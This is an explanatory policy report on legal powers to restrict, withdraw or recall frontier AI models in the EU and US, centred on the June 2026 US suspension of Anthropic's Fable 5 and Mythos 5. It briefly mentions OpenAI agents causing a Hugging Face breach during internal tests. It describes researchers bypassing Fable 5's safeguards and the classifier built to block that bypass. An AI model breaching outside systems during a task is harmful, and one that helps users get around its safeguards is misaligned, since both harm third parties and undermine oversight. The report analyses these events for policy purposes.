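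Fines take longer because the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft regulation allowed only 14, as CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) noted. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and the developer can request an extension.

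The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file under a confidentiality agreement, but they can't share it with the developer's staff. They have a week to ask the Commission to share more documents with the company. If the Commission wants to disclose information that its owner considers secret, it must give the owner a week to object. If the owner does, the Commission must give at least another week's notice before disclosing it. Such a dispute could take up most of the 21 days.

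These detailed rules on files apply only to proceedings over fines. A developer facing a restriction could still rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives a general right of access to one's file. For a short case based on a few test reports, the Commission could save time by attaching the reports to its first letter.

The delays have some value because a developer knows its model better than any outside evaluator and may be able to show within a few days that an alarming score came from a faulty setup. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, OpenAI warned of a bug that might have affected the results. Without a hearing, the Commission might discover such an error only after thousands of businesses had lost a tool they depended on.

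### How much scientific uncertainty a restriction can rest on

The EU courts have long dealt with products whose danger is suspected but unproven. A leading judgment concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council banned this use because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002 (Pfizer Animal Health v Council, case T-13/99), even though a scientific committee had advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health.

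The judgment explains the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act before scientists have fully established that a risk is real or how large it is. But the court said the authority can't rely on conjecture or a purely hypothetical risk, and the scientific data available when it acts must adequately support the claim that a risk exists. The authority also can't demand that a product carry no risk at all, because nobody could prove that.

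The court required a risk assessment with a political and a scientific part. The authority decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society. Experts assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, and their work must be independent, transparent and as thorough as the circumstances allow. If there is no time for a complete assessment, the authority can take preventive measures at very short notice if the level of risk makes them necessary. It may also depart from its advisers' conclusions, as the Council did, but it must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

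Good evaluations of AI models could meet this standard. If a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, the danger is more than conjecture, even though the true success rate is uncertain and the test network had no defenders. A forecast based only on a trend line that the next model will be able to do this would be much weaker evidence. In an intermediate case, the AI Office might have a model's high score on a set of biology questions but no trial with human participants yet. That could support an order to strengthen safeguards while a trial is run, but probably not a permanent ban.

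The ruling also affects how evaluators should write their reports. A conclusion that a model is "high risk" alone gives the Commission little evidence to defend a restriction in court. The Commission needs to know what the evaluators tested, how often the model succeeded, what they couldn't test and how the model compares with those already on sale. If the scientific panel considers the danger small and the Commission disagrees, the Commission will need other experts who can explain why.

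A restriction must also be proportionate. It must be capable of reducing the risk, no lighter measure may work as well, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. A recall will be hard to defend if the developer can block dangerous requests with a new classifier within days, but much easier if experts have broken three such classifiers in a week. The Commission can make a restriction easier to defend by setting an end date, exempting vetted users such as hospitals' security teams, and stating what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction.

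A developer could also argue that a European restriction would achieve little. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, but an attacker in another country could still use it against European targets. This objection is strongest for hacking, which can be done from anywhere, and weaker for harms to the users themselves, such as manipulation or dangerous medical advice. A restriction may still remove some hackers' easiest access to the model, but the Commission would have to explain why that benefit outweighs the loss to European defenders, who would lose access too.

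The comparison with Pfizer has limits. The ban was a general rule adopted by the Council, and the court would overturn such a rule only if it was manifestly inappropriate. Judges may look more closely at a Commission decision against one company. The precautionary principle is also best established for health and the environment, so it applies more clearly to a model that could help someone cause an epidemic than to one that could help someone rob a bank. Farmers could also manage without one growth promoter more easily than businesses could replace a model built into their software.

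### Challenges in court

A developer normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul a restriction. The court can annul an unlawful restriction but can't replace it with one of its own. It can cancel, reduce or increase fines. A developer could probably challenge an Article 93 request as well as a formal order, because ignoring the request can lead to a fine.

The measure stays in force during a court challenge unless the court's president suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the developer must apply for one and show a plausible legal case and an urgent need for protection against serious and irreparable harm. The president then weighs the developer's interests against those of the public. In very urgent cases, the president can suspend a measure provisionally before hearing the Commission.

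The early decision on whether to suspend a restriction may matter more than the final judgment. Pfizer's case ended almost four years after the Council adopted the ban. At one frontier release every 49 days, a developer would release about 28 models in that time. The court's president refused to suspend the ban in June 1999, giving more weight to public health than to Pfizer's losses. Courts don't usually treat lost revenue as irreparable, since money can compensate for it later. A large developer with other products would therefore struggle to get a suspension, while a start-up that faced bankruptcy without its only model would have a better chance.

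A weak legal basis would improve the developer's chances, which is another reason for the Commission not to rely on Article 5(3) alone. If the president suspended the first EU restriction of a model within a week, the Commission would probably hesitate much longer before trying a second.

### AI systems and national authorities

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. A system is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. If a German firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a German authority can act against the tool but can't order that company to withdraw the model.

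The July 2026 amendments moved part of this work to the AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and the Claude app. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those used in critical infrastructure and the courts. The AI Office is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

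Its powers over these systems are in some ways stronger than those over models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve data. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. Breaking a binding commitment is an explicit ground for a fine.

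Article 82 of the Act also lets an authority require measures against a high-risk system that follows the rules but still threatens health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The Act has no equally clear rule for model developers. The AI Office can't use Article 82 against a chatbot just because it has dangerous hacking skills, since a powerful model doesn't by itself make a general chatbot high-risk.

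National authorities can act fairly quickly within their own countries. If a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, they can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough, they must restrict the system on their market. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, and the Commission has six months from when the restriction is notified to decide a dispute.

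Working with the AI Office takes longer. A national authority that can't get information about a model for its investigation of a high-risk system can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's control, it can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will. A leading lab would typically release two more frontier models in that time. Officials who believe a case is urgent should call the AI Office as well as filing the form.

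The Commission has much longer to punish a breach than evaluators have to prevent one. It can fine a model developer up to five years after the conduct, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October with the same ten-year cap, under which any of six investigative steps would restart the period. The threat of a fine can influence a company's behavior before a launch, but the fine itself may come years after people have stopped using the model.

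### What the Commission had done by December 2026

In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

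By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model, ordered an interim measure or fined a model developer. Its known actions were much milder, such as the formal questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered in October. On 2 December, Mätzler was still analysing what developers could learn from the first requests for information.

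The incidents were poor candidates for a restriction, so this restraint doesn't show that the powers are too weak. OpenAI never planned to sell the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and taking GPT-5.6 Sol away from European customers would have done little to prevent another breach during an internal test. An order to isolate test environments properly would have addressed the danger more directly, but the Commission would first have had to establish that the AI Act covers a developer's internal use of an unreleased model.

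## How the United States stopped two models for 18 days, and on what legal basis

In June 2026 the American government forced two frontier models off the market, about a day after the head of another company told a senior official about a problem with one of them. Congress had never passed a law for this purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It lifted the controls 18 days later, before any court had decided whether they cover the use of an AI model over the internet. By December the Commission had still not forced a frontier model off the market.

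### From the release to the shutdown

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

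Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later added about 50 more organisations. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that this damaged trust in Anthropic and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

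Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during an unrelated call with White House officials, who suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the concern extended to every developer's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

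On Friday, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

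The order covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. The decision took about a day, from Jassy's call with Bessent to Lutnick's letter. In the EU, a developer would normally have had 10 working days just to comment.

### How the models came back

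Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The talks later resumed with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown in a leading role. According to people familiar with the talks, chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced the friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

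On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The permission extended to those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had assessed "diversion risks", the risk that the model would end up with the wrong people.

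The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help the evaluators, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research.

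The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but a persistent user may still get through. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary programmers than the old one did.

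### What testing took place, and when

Fable 5 had more outside testing than most models before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

A good record like this can become outdated. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes an earlier test, in January 2026, in which Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak (CNAS, 2026). In February, UK AISI developed a new method for attacking closed models. Officials therefore had some reason to take a new report seriously, even though earlier testers had found nothing so broad.

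It is unclear whether any government evaluator tested Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, which is also part of the department. S&P Global's account of the hearing (2026) mentions no specific test. If CAISI did test the finding, it had about a day, which could have been enough to reproduce Amazon's result but hardly enough to learn how far an attacker could extend the technique.

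During the suspension, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, which is the comparison a triage team would want first. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

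CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had paused its public reports that month, so outsiders know its verdict only from Anthropic, which benefited from it. If Anthropic described the verdict correctly, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government acted.

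The order also interrupted independent testing. UK AISI lost access while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As a result, one of the world's most experienced evaluators couldn't help settle a dispute about how dangerous the models were. The EU's cybersecurity agency faced an even longer delay.

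### The government's account

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the day after the shutdown, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between the consumer product and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused, and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem.

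Anthropic's own warnings made this case stronger. It had withheld the first Mythos model from the public, and in its launch post it described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. If only the safeguards kept the public from using those capabilities, a breach within two days was alarming whatever the researchers had found once past them, and the next person to get through might not report it.

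Officials also thought Anthropic was too relaxed. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Waiting for better evidence was risky because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 but not the answers it had already given. Semafor's source added that officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That claim comes from one unnamed person, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

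### Anthropic's account

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. The researchers had essentially asked the model to read code and fix its flaws, which is routine work for people who defend software. The flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask and that the government's response was far out of proportion.

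Anthropic also explained why a successful bypass didn't necessarily expose anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests in that margin. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many customers had complained about it. The company believed Amazon's technique had reached only requests within the margin.

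No developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, as Anthropic had admitted when it released Fable 5. It argued that recalling models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also complained that officials had presented their evidence only verbally and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers found. The company named the models it said could do the same work, so others could check the claim, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House has publicly shown that it was wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether someone could have used the same technique for harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. CAISI's reported verdict on the old safeguards makes that less likely, but the verdict would be more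 convincing if CAISI had published its tests.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before they sent the letter, and that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online. Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is less clear. The new classifier took up to two and a half weeks to develop and test, so the company could hardly have trained it within the 90-minute deadline. It could have paused the model while it investigated the report. A pause would have been expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users and a stock market listing ahead, but a voluntary pause of a few days would almost certainly have cost less than the suspension did.

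A deeper disagreement is over how dangerous a model has to be, and compared with what, before a government restricts it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model: that it adds to what attackers can already do without it, or that it has a dangerous ability, whether or not other models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first. The second is easier to administer and doesn't make a government wait for proof until the ability has spread, but applied consistently it would have covered GPT-5.5 and several older models. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider those models threats because they fell short of Mythos. That position makes sense if Fable 5 had lost all its safeguards, but those other models shared the abilities described in Amazon's report.

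### The letter and the rules it cited

The Commerce Department's export control bureau can require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the department usually keeps it confidential. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world and a product that had needed no licence before.

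Kessler testified that no interagency review took place and that the law didn't require one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. This saves time in an emergency, but it also meant nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree that a bypass found by another company justified a worldwide shutdown.

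Lutnick's letter cited two main rules. One was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when an export might help military intelligence services in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, it is odd to use this rule against Canadians and Britons, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use the models made possible.

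The department's best reply would be that a narrower order wouldn't have worked, because anyone can hide their location with commercial software. A Russian officer, for example, could pass for a customer in Toronto. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that criticised the order, also says users can easily disguise their location. But it concludes that export controls don't suit an online service, since an American could also pass a model's answers to anyone. If Anthropic had not gone further than the order and switched the models off, foreign spies who hid their nationality could still have used them.

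The other rule was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence, which helps the government's case. However, the provision concerns technologies that officials have already identified as emerging through a separate process involving several agencies.

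Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed the required steps (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also requested the test reports behind the decision, and asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Kessler's answer that no interagency review was necessary may be right for a department letter based on the military-intelligence rule, but it is much less convincing for one that depends on section 4817.

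### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the department cited the right rules, they apply only to exports. When someone in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on a computer that Anthropic owns or rents, and the user receives an answer. The government could argue that the export is the weights, the answer or the use of the model.

The weights fit the law best, because they are an identifiable piece of technology. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The department could therefore plausibly require a licence before Anthropic's foreign engineers handled the weights. But customers never receive the weights, so this argument can't justify cutting off their access to the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that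 the licence requirement could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the security problem.

A model's answers do reach the customer, and some, such as detailed help with building a cyberweapon, could meet the export rules' definition of technology. The rules define it as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item. Most answers could not meet that definition, and a ban on all use would also stop people from using Fable 5 for ordinary tasks such as translation. The department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disagreed about. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

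The remaining question is whether letting foreigners use the model counts as an export. According to Harvard Law Review, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. A court might give that inference less weight, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

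The government does have a good practical argument, which is that a rival can use distillation to copy part of a model's ability without seeing the weights. The rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working backwards from compiled software, the version that a computer runs, to something like the original code. A skilled programmer can do that, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software. If that possibility doesn't count as a release of the code, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't count as a release of the model.

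In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's view, Loveless makes the case for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to control. This is a strong argument about the law's purpose, but the department's order must also fit the wording of the regulations. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

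Anthropic could also have used an exception for software that is already widely available. That is hard to reconcile with its argument that customers use the model remotely and never receive it, since Anthropic can hardly have distributed widely a model that customers never receive. Lawyers may make both arguments in the alternative, but the one about remote use seems much stronger.

### Free speech and the lawsuit

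In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that national security can outweigh this protection.

Fable 5 raises a different question, since its users receive answers and no code. A challenger would probably do better to argue that the order stopped Americans from receiving lawful information. The order's breadth would help that argument, because it covered every subject and not just hacking. The government would reply that the order restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for Americans. Foreign citizens abroad generally can't rely on the First Amendment, so Anthropic or its American customers would have the best claims.

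One such customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. That act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a plaintiff generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

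Legion also argued that the models or their answers were "informational materials". Congress has barred the president from restricting these under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. This argument probably wouldn't have decided the case, because Lutnick's letter relied instead on the export control act, which has no such limit.

The court never ruled, because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic didn't join the case or bring its own. It had filed for a stock market listing and wanted the models back quickly, and it thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership" while the talks continued. Other developers are likely to make the same choice, because negotiating may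 put them back in business within weeks, while suing may lose them several model generations even if they win. The department could therefore use this power repeatedly without a judge ever deciding whether it exists.

### Other ways to stop or limit a release

No other American authority is a clearly better fit. The table covers federal tools and the main state laws on frontier models.

| Authority | What officials can do | Main limit on its use against a release |
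|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence for foreign access, with immediate effect | Remote use may not be an export |
| IEEPA sanctions | Block dealings with foreign countries or people | Exempts informational materials |
| Executive Order 14409 | Ask for access before release | Voluntary |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclude a company from government and defence work | Other customers can keep using the model |
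| California's SB 53 | Fine a developer up to $1 million per violation | No power to hold back a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Fine a developer up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No power to hold back a model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Require annual outside audits from 2028 | An audit doesn't delay a launch |

Treasury officials have used IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so in one respect it covers online services better than export law does. But IEEPA has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Officials could also have put frontier models on the public list of controlled technologies. The Biden administration did this for the weights of some advanced models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

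In practice, the export letter puts some pressure on companies to follow Order 14409's voluntary system. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the order. R Street objects that this amounts to the compulsory approval the order ruled out, with even less process. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners on the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the Anthropic order. After seeing Anthropic lose its best product overnight, other developers may not regard the next request as voluntary.

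The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". But on 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

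The state laws mainly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will require a report within 72 hours. These notices may help officials learn of a danger, but they would then have to persuade the developer to act. California's attorney general could perhaps ask a judge to stop a release under the state's general law on unlawful business practices, but only if the developer had broken some other rule, and the judge would have to agree that a halt was the right remedy.

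Both states considered going further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general sue to enforce the ban. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed it.

### Proposals for a federal blocking power

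Anthropic opposed the June order but supports giving the government power to block releases. In an essay published shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei proposed letting the government stop a model if outside assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks, with legal protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company repeated the idea on the night of the shutdown, asking for a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should write proper standards if the government wants to switch models on and off.

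A bipartisan Senate bill would use a simpler trigger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This would solve the access problem, since a company couldn't refuse the tests and still launch. But the ban depends only on taking part, so it would do less about a model that had gone through the tests and turned out to be dangerous.

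Opponents worry about delays and abuse of power. R Street points out that the president dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down relative to China. It also expects governments to use any loosely defined power again, against whichever company they find inconvenient. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, would rather the government strengthened computer systems against attack, because criminals will get capable models anyway. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. The accusation has some merit, because a large developer with its own safety teams can meet a licensing rule far more easily than a start-up can.

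Some of these objections apply even more strongly to the present arrangement. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the June order, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. The risk of political abuse exists even if Congress doesn't legislate, because officials have already found a power with no published criteria. Kessler expected more rules on releases but told the committee that more regulation doesn't mean more national security.

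Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns against any law that requires perfect safeguards, because no useful model could comply. Reddie prefers several layers of defence, including user vetting, monitoring and government oversight. Hoefer wants the government to publish a standard showing which of CAISI's findings lead to which restrictions. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun work on a common scale for jailbreaks, which could form part of such a standard. Anthropic's draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find the technique.

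Based on the published facts, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. It might score fairly high on the other two, because it seems to have been simple and the dispute made its general idea widely known. A government that gave most weight to added ability would have asked for a fix and left Fable 5 online, while one that gave most weight to ease of use might have wanted a temporary restriction. The companies could reasonably draft the scale, because they see the most jailbreaks, but they shouldn't decide alone what score justifies a recall.

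A statute could also keep much of the June order's speed while limiting how long an order lasts. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice", and the letter set no criteria for lifting them. Congress could make an emergency order lapse after 14 days unless the Commerce Department gave the developer its evidence in writing and persuaded a judge to extend the order. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have come back on 26 June unless the department had met both conditions.

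## Turning findings into a decision

After testing, a developer or an authority usually has at least five options between opening a model to everyone and banning it. These options need different amounts of evidence, and some are much easier to undo than others, which matters because the evidence is usually incomplete.

### The choices between full release and a ban

| Choice | Evidence it needs | How easily it can be undone |
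|---|---|---|
| Release with stronger safeguards | Skilled attackers have tried to get past the safeguards and failed | Easily, by adjusting the filters |
| Staged release | A danger is plausible, and each stage will show more about it | Easily at first, less so as customers come to depend on the model |
| Vetted users only | The model has a dangerous ability that also helps defenders | Easily, by adding users or cutting them off |
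| Time-limited hold | A reasonable suspicion, and a test or fix that will be ready by the end date | Very easily, since no customer depends on the model yet |
| Withdrawal | Strong evidence of a danger that no lighter measure would remove, or an emergency | The developer can switch the model back on, but customers may have left |

Anthropic chose stronger safeguards for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic already accepts that the model is dangerous without its filters, so it mainly needs evidence about the filters themselves. It expected to loosen them later. Starting with strict filters is sensible because users who rely on a feature will resist losing it.

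*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to a staged release in which officials approved access customer by customer. A staged release is worthwhile only if someone decides beforehand what result would stop the next stage, because otherwise it only slightly delays the model's release to everyone.

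Limiting a model to vetted users raises the problem of who gets access, because early access to a better model is also a commercial advantage. The Federation of American Scientists objects that Order 14409 has no public criteria for its "trusted partners". It wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

Anthropic placed a time-limited hold on its latest model on 30 November 2026, delaying it by six weeks to build better protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Six weeks is most of the usual gap between a leading lab's frontier releases, so the hold is a real commercial sacrifice.

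Withdrawal is the hardest on customers, who may have built products on the model, as they had before the American suspension in June.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

All five options depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that officials can order the withdrawal of a model hosted this way at any time and without notice. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer doesn't know who has copies and can't add a new filter to them or shut them down. Removing the files from the main download sites makes the model harder for newcomers to find, but people who already have it can keep using it and pass it on.

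A model's size gives some protection by limiting who can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. That would stop most amateurs, but it would hardly stop a government or a criminal group that can rent servers.

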